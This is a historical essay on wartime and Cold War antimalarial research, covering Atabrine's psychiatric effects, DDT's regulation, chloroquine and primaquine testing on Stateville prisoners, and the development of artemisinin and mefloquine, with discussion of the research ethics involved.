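*Psychoses Associated with the Administration of Atabrine*, published in 1947, covers 43 cases, 34 of them after the smaller preventive doses. It does not state how many men had taken the drug, so the rate at those doses could have been one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The Fort Knox study was too small to establish the rate. Its doctors saw no clear toxic reaction in 250 men over three months, but even if the drug made 2 in every 1,000 men psychotic, a group of that size would have about a 60 percent chance of including no cases.

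Doctors established that Atabrine was the cause by giving it again. In the series of 43, they retested 20 patients, including five whose psychosis they attributed mainly to sensitivity to the drug. All five became psychotic again. In the island series, two patients relapsed when they took Atabrine again, and an experimental subject who had never had malaria became mildly psychotic. These tests were persuasive, but in retesting patients the doctors deliberately risked causing another psychosis in people who had recovered from one.

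Most patients recovered, and 37 of the 43 men returned to duty. Eight of the 28 on the island did not recover adequately. Their doctors observed only two patients for more than a month, so nobody knows how many had lasting illness.

Milder effects were much more common. *Psychiatric effects of malaria and anti-malarial drugs* (Nevin and Croft, 2016) describes a later study of 31 healthy Army medical officers who volunteered to take Atabrine. At preventive doses, 29 percent had mild complaints, chiefly disturbed sleep and strange dreams. At treatment doses, 77 percent had some mental disturbance, and three men, about 10 percent, became psychotic. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and without an untreated group the study could not show how many of the bad dreams the drug had caused. But it suggests that hospital counts had missed most of the milder effects. Nevin and Croft report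 that wartime officials had given planned toxicity studies a low priority, calling them of "minor importance," and had restricted publication of the psychiatric findings.

The safety margin also varied from man to man. In a Fort Knox group on the lowest preventive dose, plasma levels of Atabrine averaged 12 micrograms per liter but ranged from 5 to 85. By the laboratory's formula, an average patient treated with 0.3 grams a day would reach only about 33 after a week. A few of the Fort Knox men therefore had higher levels than a typical patient under treatment. It is unclear whether they were in more danger, because the doctors who studied the 43 psychoses found that blood levels did not reliably identify such cases.

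Even so, the drug did far more good than harm to troops in heavily malarial areas. At the rate seen in the New Guinea trial, 1,000 unprotected men would have had about 220 cases of falciparum malaria. If preventive doses had caused psychosis at the higher of the two treatment rates, which is unlikely, 1,000 men on Atabrine would have had about five cases of psychosis.

Atabrine's share of the wider fall in malaria is harder to establish. Pharmacy History (2009) reports a rate of 26 per 1,000 in November 1944 and attributes most of the fall to the drug. The Army's official history calls the Army's special malaria control units, which drained and sprayed mosquito breeding sites, the decisive factor. Oliver McCoy, who wrote the history's chapter on the subject, had directed the Army office that helped organize those units. The Army expanded the units and improved its use of Atabrine over the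 same two years, so the overall rates cannot show how much each contributed.

### Making soldiers take it

Atabrine worked only if soldiers took it, and many were reluctant because it turned their skin yellow, upset their stomachs and was rumored to cause impotence. Gross and Sampat list loss of virility as a side effect, but HistoryNet calls the story false and blames Japanese propaganda. The War Department answered popular beliefs about Atabrine in a June 1943 bulletin, reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*. The rumor probably did more damage because the Army had issued the drug before it could give soldiers good evidence about side effects. Official assurances were also less believable when men could see their own skin changing color.

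Commanders relied more on compulsion. Some had men swallow their tablets under supervision or ordered surprise checks. One officer recalled that at Finschhafen in New Guinea, a member of the Women's Army Corps tossed a tablet into each man's open mouth as he passed along the meal line. *The Deanes’ malarias and the antimalarial drugs in 1939 and the 1940s* reports that Fairley persuaded the Australian Army to require a tablet every day in malarial areas and for four weeks after leaving them.

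Officers in the Southwest Pacific could blame a soldier for catching malaria even if he had taken every Atabrine tablet, because many people there came to treat a case as proof that he had skipped some. The Cairns and New Guinea results gave this belief some support, but the Fort Knox figures imply that about 3 percent of men on any given dose had half the average plasma level or less, and some falciparum strains were resistant to the drug. Two Brazilian malariologists, Leônidas and Maria Deane, suspected resistance in 1943, when high doses failed to cure a man who had been taking Atabrine preventively.

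Compulsion also failed when soldiers were under stress. *Malaria During Special Forces Operations in the Indo-Pacific Region* quotes a medical officer with Merrill's Marauders, an American infantry unit that fought behind Japanese lines in Burma. As the men became exhausted and sick in 1944, they stopped taking Atabrine, and their doctors believed many welcomed malaria as a way out.

### DDT

While doctors were still adjusting the Atabrine dose and OSRD's contractors were screening thousands of possible replacements, the Army gained a new insecticide to use against mosquitoes, DDT. Paul Müller, a Swiss chemist, had discovered in 1939 that it kills insects. In February 1943 a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Orlando, Florida, reported that it was remarkably effective against the larvae of malaria mosquitoes.

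Toxicity studies ran alongside the field trials. By September 1943 they had progressed far enough for a National Research Council conference to recommend DDT within limits: a 5 percent solution in kerosene on surfaces where insects settled, and oil or dust containing up to 10 percent on water where mosquitoes bred. Only seven months had passed since the Orlando report. Studies of that length could show whether DDT quickly poisoned the people who handled it, but not what years of repeated use would do. Yet DDT's main advantage was that it kept killing insects on a sprayed wall long after the kerosene had dried.

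The Army scaled up its use of DDT quickly. In September 1943 it sent about 50 pounds to each of five overseas theaters for trials. In April 1944 it had 50,000 pounds to distribute. In Panama, aircraft sprayed jungle with 0.4 pounds of DDT per acre, which killed more than 90 percent of the adult malaria mosquitoes and nearly all the larvae. Between March and May 1944, Army planners raised their estimate of how much DDT they needed about eightfold, largely because of aerial spraying.

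Officials knew by then that DDT could also kill fish, other wildlife and insects useful to farmers. In March 1945 the Army and the Public Health Service agreed to prevent indiscriminate spraying from aircraft in the United States. From July 10, military bases there needed approval from the Army Committee for Insect and Rodent Control before spraying DDT from the air. The committee approved nine projects that year.

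These rules covered only the military. Later in 1945 the government released DDT for civilian sale, and households, farmers and towns could use it without asking the Army's committee. Over the next two decades biologists found that DDT persists in soil and water, collects in animal fat and becomes more concentrated up the food chain. One of its breakdown products thins the eggshells of birds of prey. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made the evidence widely known in 1962. The Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all uses in the United States in 1972.

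Atabrine use was corrected much sooner than DDT use because the drug's worst effects usually appeared within days or weeks, in patients whom doctors were already watching. Doctors could stop the drug, see the patient improve, and sometimes confirm the cause by giving it again. The Army also had a reason to act, since it lost the service of soldiers who became psychotic, and its doctors could order a change in dose. They were slower to recognize the milder effects, which looked like ordinary strain or malaria. Disturbed dreams were an early warning with Atabrine, and again decades later with mefloquine, another antimalarial.

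DDT's worst effects built up over years, often in animals far from where anyone had sprayed. A farmer could see the dead insects but had no way to connect his spraying with a falcon's broken eggs, and he did not bear the loss. Stopping DDT use also reduced exposure more slowly than stopping Atabrine. Half of the Atabrine in a man's plasma disappears in a week, so about 3 percent remains after five weeks. If a chemical in soil takes ten years to fall by half, about 70 percent is still there five years after the last spraying. The power to refuse a use in advance matters more when nobody can take the chemical back. The wartime committee could refuse a project before it began, but no civilian body had the same power over ordinary users when DDT went on sale.

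## Chloroquine and primaquine: mass screening and tests on prisoners

Atabrine kept infected soldiers on duty, but it turned their skin yellow and did not kill the dormant vivax parasites in their livers. While the Army worked out how to use it, OSRD's contractors looked for a better drug to replace it and another to kill the dormant parasites. They found chloroquine for the first purpose and primaquine for the second. Neither was ready before the war ended, and doctors tested both on prisoners.

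### Thousands of compounds and too few patients

Slater (2004), in *Malaria Chemotherapy and the “Kaleidoscopic” Organisation of Biomedical Research*, calls the search arguably the largest biomedical research effort of the first half of the twentieth century and counts about 14,000 compounds. Coatney (1962), in *Pitfalls in a Discovery*, puts the number at about 16,000, of which researchers tried about 80 in people. Coatney sat on the board that coordinated the program, so he knew it well but was not a detached observer.

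Firms, universities and government laboratories supplied the compounds. Human malaria would not grow in convenient laboratory animals, so testing groups infected canaries, chicks and turkeys with bird malarias. They measured how well each compound suppressed the infection compared with quinine. The best compounds went on to toxicity studies in larger animals, and a few of those were then tested in patients.

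Confidential minutes in the Board for the Coordination of Malarial Studies' *Bulletin on Malaria Research* (1945) report that drugs that suppressed malaria in birds usually did so in people. But one sulfa drug prevented infection in all three birds and failed to prevent either falciparum or vivax malaria in people. No animal test could reliably identify a drug that would stop vivax from relapsing, so the researchers needed human trials. James Shannon, who had supervised the Atabrine dosing studies, told contractors in July 1945 that a rough evaluation of one drug took about six patients and thirty days, and that comparing two similar drugs took thirty patients and ninety days. He warned that choosing among the candidates for a relapse drug would use up the patients available for other work.

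### What the firms would share

University chemists could not make enough compounds for screening on this scale, so the program needed the drug companies, which wanted their commercial interests protected. Coatney reports that the organizers still had not found a way to do this in the spring of 1942. In July they set up a Survey Office at Johns Hopkins University to collect compounds and test results, and by November all the firms had accepted its terms. The office had what Coatney calls "open files," so it presumably held other records in confidence. Under such an arrangement, a firm could have a compound tested without showing its formula to competitors, but chemists elsewhere could not use the confidential results in their own work.

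Distillations' *Bad Air* (2009), a review of Slater's book on the program, describes a conflict between protecting the firms and meeting the government's need for huge quantities of drugs. The firms had leverage because they could stop sending compounds. In 1944 some researchers hoped that the government could patent chloroquine. They then learned that existing patents covered nearly the whole chemical family, and OSRD's lawyers confirmed that Winthrop Chemical, a New York company, owned the ones on chloroquine. The board thought it best not to raise patents with the firms for fear of alienating them. OSRD still asked the board to report any compound that worked at least as well in people as Atabrine.

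### A drug rejected after four patients

Winthrop owed its patents to a cartel agreement with the German company Bayer. In 1934 Hans Andersag, a Bayer chemist, had made a compound he called Resochin, now known as chloroquine. His colleague Walter Kikuth found that in birds it was as effective as Atabrine but slightly more toxic. Franz Sioli then tried it on four patients with syphilis of the brain at a psychiatric clinic in Düsseldorf. No record of the trial survives, but Sioli reportedly judged the drug as effective as Atabrine and "too toxic for practical use in humans."

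Bayer dropped Resochin partly because it was still struggling to sell Atabrine against Dutch quinine and had little use for a second antimalarial without a clear advantage. The company asked Andersag for a less toxic drug. In 1936 his team made sontochin, which is Resochin with one small chemical group added. By the end of 1939, German doctors had treated more than 1,100 malaria patients with sontochin.

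Winthrop received instructions for making sontochin in May 1939. In January 1941 a researcher at the Rockefeller Foundation told the company that the drug worked in canaries, but Winthrop did not pass on the result until it had accepted the Survey Office's terms almost two years later. A panel of pharmacologists agreed in January 1943 that the drug deserved more work. Sontochin is a 4-aminoquinoline, with a nitrogen-containing side chain attached at position 4 of a double ring, but the chairman mistook it for an 8-aminoquinoline, a member of a different family, and wrote that nobody needed to study more of those. Nobody corrected him, and the results stayed in the open files.

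The Americans came across sontochin again in Tunisia. A French doctor, Jean Schneider, had been testing it there for a company that had received it from Bayer. After the Allies took Tunis in May 1943, he gave the US Army 5,000 tablets and his clinical records. The tablets and records became separated in Washington, so the malaria researchers heard that the Army had captured the drug from the enemy. In September chemists worked out its structure and found it matched the compound in the files. Coatney recalls "havoc bordering on hysteria." Officials gave sontochin a new survey number and declared its biological data secret under the Espionage Act. The order can hardly have kept much from Germany, since Bayer had invented the drug, patented it and tested it on people.

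The mistake mattered less than it first seemed to, because trials in 1944 found sontochin no better than Atabrine. The delay in studying related compounds mattered more. The chemist Kenneth Blanchard had already proposed making a group of them that included chloroquine, but no one was interested. Chloroquine's formula had been in print since March 1941, in a Winthrop patent that described 23 compounds of the family. The researchers did not ask Winthrop to make chloroquine until November 1943. If they had followed up the canary results in January, it might have been ready early in 1945, which would still have been too late for the worst malaria of the Pacific war.

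Bayer's test was hasty, and not only because four patients were too few to establish how toxic Resochin was. A drug's toxicity matters only in relation to the dose that works. If one drug works at 100 milligrams and causes harm at 400, while another works at 10 and causes harm at 200, the second is twice as toxic by weight but has a safety margin five times as wide. When Americans tested chloroquine, it was nine times as toxic as sontochin in dogs in the short term, but four times less toxic in monkeys over a longer period. A program that stopped after the dog tests might have rejected chloroquine again. According to the Board for the Coordination of Malarial Studies, Shannon reported in July 1945 that chloroquine caused toxic reactions in people only at blood levels 25 to 50 times those needed to suppress malaria.

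A wrong rejection is also harder to discover than a wrong approval, because doctors see the patients injured by a harmful drug on the market, but nobody takes a good drug that a company has dropped, so no new evidence appears. Bayer's chemists later spoke of the "Resochin error," but the company had gone on to test sontochin instead of returning to the better drug.

The board named chloroquine the drug of choice in December 1945, and the armed forces added it to their supply lists in July 1947. Soldiers could take it once a week instead of daily, and it did not color their skin. Civilians soon used it widely too. Coatney reports that the US foreign aid agency bought more than 137 million tablets in fiscal year 1962. Tognotti (2009), in *War and Disease*, relays Slater's caution that this civilian use was a side effect of a program that never planned for poor civilians in malarial countries.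 *The past, present and future of anti-malarial medicines* dates the first reports of resistance to the 1950s. Many strains no longer respond to chloroquine, though doctors still use it against vivax malaria where it works.

### Infecting prisoners at Stateville

OSRD partly solved its shortage of patients by contracting with the University of Chicago, which opened a research unit in 1944 at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois. Alf Alving, a kidney specialist, ran it. *Procedures Used at Stateville Penitentiary for the Testing of Potential Antimalarial Agents* (Alving, Craige and colleagues, 1948) reports that about 500 prisoners volunteered. The doctors accepted healthy white men, nearly all between 21 and 40, with at least 18 months left in the prison. They excluded Black prisoners in case some had immunity to malaria.

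The parasite was a vivax strain from a soldier who had probably caught it in New Guinea. It relapsed quickly and often, so the doctors could judge a treatment in months. They kept the strain alive mainly by passing infected blood between psychotic patients at Manteno State Hospital. Each volunteer was bitten by ten mosquitoes that had fed on infected people. The same insects usually bit three men in turn, at least one of whom received no drug. If only the untreated men fell ill, the doctors could be fairly confident that the drug had protected the others.

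In a prevention test, three to five men took a drug for eight days, beginning the day before the mosquito bites. In most treatment tests, doctors began treating a man only after they had seen parasites in his blood on two consecutive days and his temperature had reached 102°F. Nathan Leopold, a convicted murderer who was both a subject and a technician on the project, wrote that the control subjects had to endure five days of such fever. According to *Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011), he recalled that nearly everyone reached 106°F before treatment.

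In *Comparison of Chloroquine, Quinacrine (Atabrine), and Quinine*, Pullman, Craige and colleagues (1948) compared the three main drugs in 39 infected men. Chloroquine cleared the parasites from most men's blood in two days, compared with three for Atabrine and four for quinine. But 37 of the 39 men relapsed, including all eight who had taken chloroquine. Half of the chloroquine patients had relapsed after about two months, compared with 34 days for Atabrine and 15 for quinine. Chloroquine could replace Atabrine, but the program still needed a drug for the dormant parasites that caused the relapses.

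Ernest Beutler, one of the doctors, recalled explaining the plan to eight or ten men at a time, asking for questions and handing out mimeographed forms, which they signed in front of a guard. By signing, each man accepted all the risks and released the university and the state from responsibility. Volunteers received between $10 and $100. Leopold objected to the payment, but Alving told him that the contract would not be legal without it.

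Accounts conflict on whether the tests killed anyone. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that no volunteer had died but that many had become violently ill. Leopold's memoir describes one death that he connected with the drug tests. Nobody studied the men over the long term. Leopold had two heart attacks while on the project and died of heart failure in 1971. Some synthetic antimalarials can cause heart failure, but his case alone cannot show whether the drugs caused his.

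### A year on chloroquine

The Stateville doctors also gave chloroquine to uninfected prisoners to find out how much a person could safely take. The recommended preventive dose was 0.3 grams a week. Alving, Eichelberger and colleagues (1948), in *Studies on the Chronic Toxicity of Chloroquine (SN-7618)*, divided 40 men into two groups. One took 0.5 grams a week for a year. The other took 0.3 grams a day for 77 days and then joined the weekly schedule. All the men took placebos for a week beforehand and for two months afterward.

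| | Weekly group (20 men) | Daily group (20 men), first 77 days |
|---|---|---|
| Dose compared with the recommended one | 1.7 times | 7 times |
| Difficulty changing focus | Occasional | Half the men |
| Changes in heart tracing | None reported | 12 men |
| Bleached hair | Possibly one man | All the blond men |
| Skin eruption | 2 men | None reported |

Men in both groups had headaches and lost a little weight. None of these effects disabled anyone, and those in the daily group faded or disappeared after the dose fell. During the daily phase, the average blood level of chloroquine was about 20 times the level needed to suppress malaria. The doctors concluded that chloroquine was safe at the recommended dose.

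That was a reasonable conclusion about common effects that appear within a year, and the Army had issued Atabrine before it had comparable evidence. But 40 men were too few to reveal a rare injury, and ten of them did not complete the year. Doctors later prescribed chloroquine daily for arthritis and lupus, and found that some patients who took it for years suffered permanent retinal damage. The prisoners' trouble with focusing was a separate, temporary problem and not an early sign of that damage.

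### Primaquine and the prisoners who reacted

Pamaquine, a German drug from the 1920s, seemed to kill the dormant parasites, but it was toxic, and more so when combined with Atabrine. In 1943 the US Surgeon General forbade doctors to use the two together against relapses. According to *Origins and implications of neglect of G6PD deficiency and primaquine toxicity*, the board then limited its search for a replacement to pamaquine's family, the 8-aminoquinolines, because it wanted a drug quickly and knew that this family worked.

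Animal tests eliminated some dangerous candidates. Some 8-aminoquinolines caused irreversible nervous system damage in monkeys, and chemists learned which side chains to avoid. But these tests could not reveal a danger that depended on a person's inherited chemistry. Researchers tested about two dozen candidates on prisoners, mostly at Stateville, and settled on primaquine in 1950. American troops in Korea were soon taking 15 milligrams a day for 14 days, and the United States licensed the drug in 1952.

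Doctors had long suspected that pamaquine was especially dangerous to people who were not white. The Stateville doctors had accepted only white men, which left out many of the people most likely to react badly to a related drug. They began studying Black prisoners in 1950. According to a historical study by Hannah Allen and James Tabery, described in The Microbiologist, up to 10 percent of these men had acute reactions in which primaquine destroyed their red blood cells faster than their bodies could replace them. Those who reacted had nausea, exhaustion and dark urine, and some had failing kidneys. At a rate of 10 percent, a trial in 20 Black men would have had an 88 percent chance of including at least one case.

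In 1956 Alving's team traced the reaction to an inherited shortage of an enzyme, glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD), which helps protect red cells from chemical damage. In the variant most common in Africa, young red cells have nearly normal amounts of the enzyme and lose it as they age. The first doses of primaquine destroy the old cells, and the young ones that replace them can survive further doses. Three men with this variant took 30 milligrams a day for 120 days, and their blood counts recovered after an initial fall. In the variant common around the Mediterranean, even the youngest cells have very little of the enzyme. Each dose makes the anemia worse, and some patients have died.

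The discovery helped found pharmacogenetics, the study of how a person's genes affect the response to drugs, but it did much less for people taking primaquine. The Army thought its soldiers tolerated the 15-milligram dose well enough and did not routinely test them for the deficiency until about 2006. As late as 1981 the World Health Organization described the reaction to this dose as generally mild and self-limiting. *Origins and implications* traces that confidence to reactions in a few otherwise healthy African American men, although more than 400 million people have the deficiency, many with more dangerous variants. One later review estimated one death in about 620,000 treatments, but it relied on data from countries with poor systems for reporting drug injuries.

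### Nuremberg and the Green report

German doctors on trial at Nuremberg for experiments on concentration camp prisoners cited the Stateville experiments in their defense. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist and expert witness for the prosecution, replied that the Illinois prisoners had consented. He cited a committee, which he chaired, that Governor Dwight Green of Illinois had appointed to review the use of prisoners in research. The committee had not yet met when Ivy testified in 1947. In its findings, published the next year and known as the Green report, the committee called the Stateville experiments ideal. It also warned that too large a cut in a prisoner's sentence could amount to undue influence.

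Ivy was right that the two cases were very different. *History of Human Challenge Studies* describes how German and Japanese researchers forced prisoners into experiments, infected them with deadly diseases and tortured or murdered some. At Stateville, men could decline, and the doctors treated those who became ill. Beutler recalled there were always more volunteers than places, and Leopold insisted he had fought to be included. Both had reason to defend the project, but their accounts agree. The volunteers also knew doctors were experimenting on them, unlike hospital patients whom Manhattan Project doctors injected with plutonium.

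But the Green report's warning about shorter sentences applied to Stateville. In 1945 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* had told its readers that the prisoners volunteered without any promise of reward. Harcourt reports that in February 1947 Governor Green promised 445 of the wartime volunteers special consideration for parole or clemency, and that his successor granted 317 of them parole or a shorter sentence. The parole board usually took two years off a sentence. Later volunteers had good reason to expect the leniency that the first could only hope for.

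Escape from fear and violence was another reason to volunteer, according to Norval Morris, a law professor who studied Stateville. He nevertheless opposed a complete ban on experiments with prisoners, arguing that they could give free consent if someone protected it. His argument is a fair objection to treating every prisoner's choice as worthless, but the wartime project had little such protection, and the doctors who needed subjects were also the people who explained the risks to them.

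The volunteers' consent cannot justify the treatment of the patients at Manteno or of the Black prisoners after the war. At Manteno, doctors infected psychotic patients with a malaria parasite to keep it available for experiments, and Alving and colleagues do not mention asking the patients for consent. Allen and Tabery found that the researchers published information that could identify the Black prisoners, recruited members of their families and paid them less than white prisoners.

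*The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) traces how commentators first praised the project as a model of ethical research and later came to see it as a leading example of abuse. The critics' case is strongest for the later years. In 1944 the doctors could cite the thousands of soldiers with malaria and the lack of a good drug to prevent relapses. By 1952 they had both chloroquine and primaquine, but they went on infecting prisoners at Stateville until 1974.

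## Vietnam War antimalarials: Project 523 and mefloquine

By the mid-1960s, chloroquine was failing against falciparum malaria in Southeast Asia, just as large armies were moving into malarial areas to fight the Vietnam War. The US Army and Marines had nearly 82,000 cases of malaria between 1965 and 1971. Yan repeats this figure in *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao's China* but warns that exact numbers are hard to confirm. North Vietnam's soldiers were dying of malaria too. Governments on both sides set up programs to find a new drug. The US Army's program at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in Washington produced mefloquine, and China's secret Project 523 produced artemisinin.

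### A military project in the Cultural Revolution

According to Yan, North Vietnam asked China for help in 1964. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* (Maude, Woodrow and White, 2010) dates the request to May 1967, but Chinese army researchers were already working on malaria in 1964, so the earlier date fits better. The national program began with a secret meeting in Beijing that opened on May 23, 1967, and Project 523 took its number from that date. The state science commission and the army's logistics department ran it together. Regional offices under military supervision coordinated groups working on synthetic drugs, traditional medicines, mosquito repellents and prevention in the field. More than 60 research organizations and about 500 scientists took part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artemisinin's Rocky Road to Globalization*.

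Mao's Cultural Revolution had stopped most Chinese research by then, but the army's sponsorship protected Project 523, though not completely. Faurant (2011), in *From bark to weed*, reports that the scientists had been promised protection from the Red Guards, Mao's young militants, but still hid samples in small flasks and kept their records in old books. In 1970 a political purge halted the project's work at the Institute of Chinese Materia Medica in Beijing, where Tu Youyou, a specialist in medicinal plants, led a group. She resumed work in July 1971.

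Researchers inside the project shared a good deal of information. In 1969 Tu compiled 640 traditional remedies in a brochure, which the project office passed to other groups. When she reported her best result to a national meeting in March 1972, other institutes wrote to ask how she had obtained it, and her team told them. This sharing was closer to CMR's practice than to the compartmentalization in the rest of OSRD.

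### An extract made without boiling

The project screened several thousand compounds between 1967 and 1969 without finding a useful drug. Tu's group then tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs in infected mice. Sweet wormwood, or qinghao in Chinese, gave one promising result that the group could not repeat. Tu went back to a fourth-century handbook in which the physician Ge Hong advised soaking a handful of the plant in water, wringing it out and drinking the juice. The recipe used no heat, whereas herbalists usually boiled their plants, and Tu guessed that heat had been destroying the active ingredient.

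In September 1971 the group began extracting the plant with ethyl ether, which boils at about 35°C. They washed the extract with an alkaline solution to remove a toxic acidic part that had no effect on malaria. On October 4 the remaining neutral part, sample 191, cleared every parasite from mice given one gram per kilogram of body weight for three days. It worked in monkeys that winter, and in November 1972 the group isolated the active compound, artemisinin, as crystals.

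Tu's explanation may be only partly right. Klayman, a Walter Reed chemist, reported in his 1985 review *Qinghaosu (Artemisinin)* that the pure crystals withstand heat remarkably well but dissolve poorly in water and break down in alcohol and similar solvents. The change of solvent may therefore have mattered as much as the lower temperature.

### The researchers take it first

The group had little animal data on safety. Tu (2011) recalls in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* that the Cultural Revolution had left "no practical ways" to run trials of new drugs. In 1972 she and several colleagues took the extract themselves. They spent a week in a Beijing hospital, noticed no side effects and went on to treat patients.

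This was a testing shortcut, but the people who bore the risk understood it best. They were freer than the Stateville prisoners, although a junior member of a military project may have found it hard to refuse. The test was also weak because a handful of people could reveal only very common reactions.

Making the extract may have been more dangerous than taking it. The group worked with ether in household water vats, in poorly ventilated rooms. In her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin*, Tu (2015) recalls that some colleagues' health deteriorated, and Yan reports that Tu herself developed toxic hepatitis.

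Between August and October 1972, the team treated 21 patients on Hainan, at three dose levels, and nine more in a Beijing hospital. Tu reports success in all 30, though the project office's notice that November put the drug's efficacy at "over 90%." The team had no control group, and 30 successes in 30 patients are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

A larger problem was that malaria could return after the drug appeared to clear the parasites from the blood, because a few parasites, too scarce to see under a microscope, can survive and multiply again. By 1979 the project had treated 2,099 patients, and nearly all recovered quickly. But according to Klayman's summary, falciparum malaria came back within a month in 10.5 percent of patients who received one injected form of the drug and in 85 percent of those who took tablets.

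Faurant, who later negotiated a French company's license for one of the drugs, calls these trials the uncontrolled distribution of an experimental drug by village health workers. At least one trial was better. *The history of controlled clinical trials in China. Part 2* (Yu, Chen and Podolsky, 2025) describes a randomized comparison, published in 1979, in which 50 patients received artemisinin and 30 received chloroquine. All 80 were cured. But if chloroquine cured everyone who took it, few of these patients can have had the resistant malaria for which China needed artemisinin.

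### Thirty-four years to world use

| Year | Step | Years since the first patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | First 30 patients treated | 0 |
| 1977 | Chemical structure published, in Chinese | 5 |
| 1979 | Clinical results published in English | 7 |
| 1981 | Chinese scientists present the drug to the World Health Organization (WHO) in Beijing | 9 |
| 1999 | Novartis launches a tablet combining an artemisinin derivative with a second drug | 27 |
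| 2001 | WHO recommends such combinations where older drugs are failing | 29 |
| 2006 | WHO recommends them as first-line treatment for falciparum malaria in all affected countries | 34 |

The Vietnam War was over by the time the clinical results appeared. Chinese troops were the first to use the new drugs in the field, when they invaded Vietnam in 1979. WHO changed its policy in several steps, so accounts date the change anywhere from 2001 to 2006.

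Secrecy directly explains the first five to seven years of delay, and it caused a shorter delay later. Klayman found that the Chinese papers mentioned ether but gave no other extraction details. When WHO officials asked for plant samples and the method in 1981, the Chinese representatives were reluctant to share them. Walter Reed chemists found sweet wormwood growing around Washington and had isolated the drug from it by 1983, so withholding the method delayed them by about two years. By then China may have been protecting a product more than a military secret. It had no patent law in force until 1985, and the method for making the drug was the main thing it could still withhold.

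Manufacturing standards held up Chinese products for much longer. In 1982 representatives of TDR, WHO's tropical disease research program, toured Chinese drug factories. None of the factories met the FDA's rules for good manufacturing practice, which are meant to ensure that every batch is clean and of the same strength. Participants at a 2001 meeting in Shanghai reached much the same conclusion about a newer drug combination, according to *MMV in partnership*. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that WHO did not list any Chinese company's antimalarial for purchase until 2007.

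Cold War distrust is harder to separate from these doubts about quality. TDR had strong US Army representation, and in 1983 it recommended that Walter Reed work with the Chinese. Yan attributes the failure of that collaboration partly to mistrust between the two countries. *A Brief History of Qinghaosu* (White, Hien and Nosten, 2015) is scathing about TDR's subsequent decisions. TDR chose to develop a derivative that Chinese chemists had already made and rejected, and it concentrated on oily injections, although tablets and an intravenous drug later became the standard treatments.

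The lack of patents helped some countries and discouraged investment elsewhere. Vietnam was making its own artemisinin by the late 1980s without needing permission. But a Western company that paid for new studies could not easily keep competitors from profiting from them. China did patent the combination of artemether, an artemisinin derivative, with lumefantrine, another Project 523 drug. In 1994 it sold the foreign rights to the Swiss company that became Novartis for a 4 percent royalty. Novartis later supplied the combination to public health systems at cost, about $2.40 a patient. Some Chinese firms complained that they could sell a similar product for $1.

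Faurant's negotiations suggest that much of the delay was avoidable. His company, Rhône-Poulenc Rorer, signed a contract for injectable artemether in 1990. Although it had to rewrite the whole technical file and pay for new animal studies of a drug that doctors had already given to thousands of people, it launched the product in 1993, with approval for limited use in French hospitals. A company willing to pay could therefore close much of the gap in about three years, but none did so for most of the 1980s.

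The later delays probably led to far more deaths than the wartime secrecy did. Chloroquine still worked in most of Africa in the 1970s but often failed by the 1990s. White and colleagues argue that the continued use of failing drugs was killing millions of people, mostly African children, while international donors hesitated to pay for combination treatments.

The hesitation had some basis. In 1994 Walter Reed researchers reported that high doses of two artemisinin derivatives caused fatal brain damage in rats and dogs. Loose control of the drug also did harm. For decades, shops in Cambodia sold artemisinins without a partner drug, often in courses that were too short, and fakes were mixed in with the real drugs. Weak doses favor resistant parasites, much as heavy use of penicillin had favored resistant staphylococci. In 2008 researchers reported resistance in western Cambodia.

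### A quarter of a million compounds

Walter Reed used OSRD's method on a much larger scale. Its chemists screened more than 250,000 compounds over 12 years, compared with 14,000 to 16,000 in the wartime program. In the 1970s the effort produced mefloquine, a synthetic relative of quinine. In her lecture, Tu dismisses the effort as having found nothing by 1972, but that is too early to judge it. It also produced halofantrine, which can harm the heart, and tafenoquine, which came into use against relapsing vivax malaria some 40 years after its discovery, as *The past, present and future of anti-malarial medicines* recounts.

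Doctors first tested mefloquine in the 1970s on volunteers who included prisoners in Illinois, and then on malaria patients in several countries. In one trial, Chinese doctors on Hainan compared mefloquine with artemisinin in patients with chloroquine-resistant falciparum malaria. Artemisinin cleared parasites from the blood faster, but mefloquine cured far more people. The FDA licensed mefloquine in 1989, and the Swiss company Roche sold it as Lariam. Travelers and soldiers liked it because they needed only one tablet a week.

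A weekly tablet of mefloquine is enough because the body takes about three weeks to remove half of a dose. It removes half of a dose of an artemisinin in a few hours. If that takes four hours, less than 2 percent of the artemisinin is left after a day, compared with about 97 percent of the mefloquine. Because mefloquine stays in the body so long, surviving malaria parasites have little chance to recover, but a person who reacts badly to the drug cannot get rid of it quickly.

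Mefloquine was later used mostly by healthy people, who took it for weeks or months to prevent malaria. Tests on patients were a poor guide to this use, because patients take the drug once or for a few days and doctors may blame the malaria for any mental symptoms, as they had with Atabrine. *Malaria Prevention, Mefloquine Neurotoxicity, Neuropsychiatric Illness, and Risk-Benefit Analysis* (McCarthy 2015), a review by an Australian Army officer, found few civilian studies in which doctors examined long-term users, and only one study of lasting psychiatric effects. That study covered only people who had already reported a bad reaction to a drug regulator, so it could not be used to estimate how common those effects were.

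### How the warnings grew

Doctors were reporting psychiatric reactions to mefloquine by 1989, the year the FDA licensed it. The known effects include insomnia, vivid nightmares, dizziness, hallucinations, paranoia and suicidal thoughts. In 2006 researchers found that the drug is toxic to nerve cells. The FDA added a boxed warning, its strongest kind, in 2013, after the US military had been giving mefloquine to soldiers for nearly a quarter of a century.

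Researchers still dispute how often mefloquine causes lasting injury. Papers published in 2013 and 2014 described a long-term syndrome affecting the brainstem and the sense of balance. McCarthy considers mefloquine a plausible cause but acknowledges uncertainty about the dose and the mechanism. Soldiers are especially difficult to study because post-traumatic stress and head injuries cause many of the same symptoms. A doctor can easily miss a drug injury in a veteran, or blame the drug for symptoms caused by combat. *The past, present and future* is more cautious and refers only to a "perception" of toxicity.

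McCarthy also argues that the authorities could have foreseen the danger. This is persuasive for the short-term reactions, since Atabrine, another quinoline drug, had caused psychosis in the 1940s. It is less persuasive for permanent damage, which few people had looked for with any of these drugs. The Australian military restricted mefloquine's general use from the start, but it also enrolled many soldiers in trials of the drug.

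### One treatment from two programs

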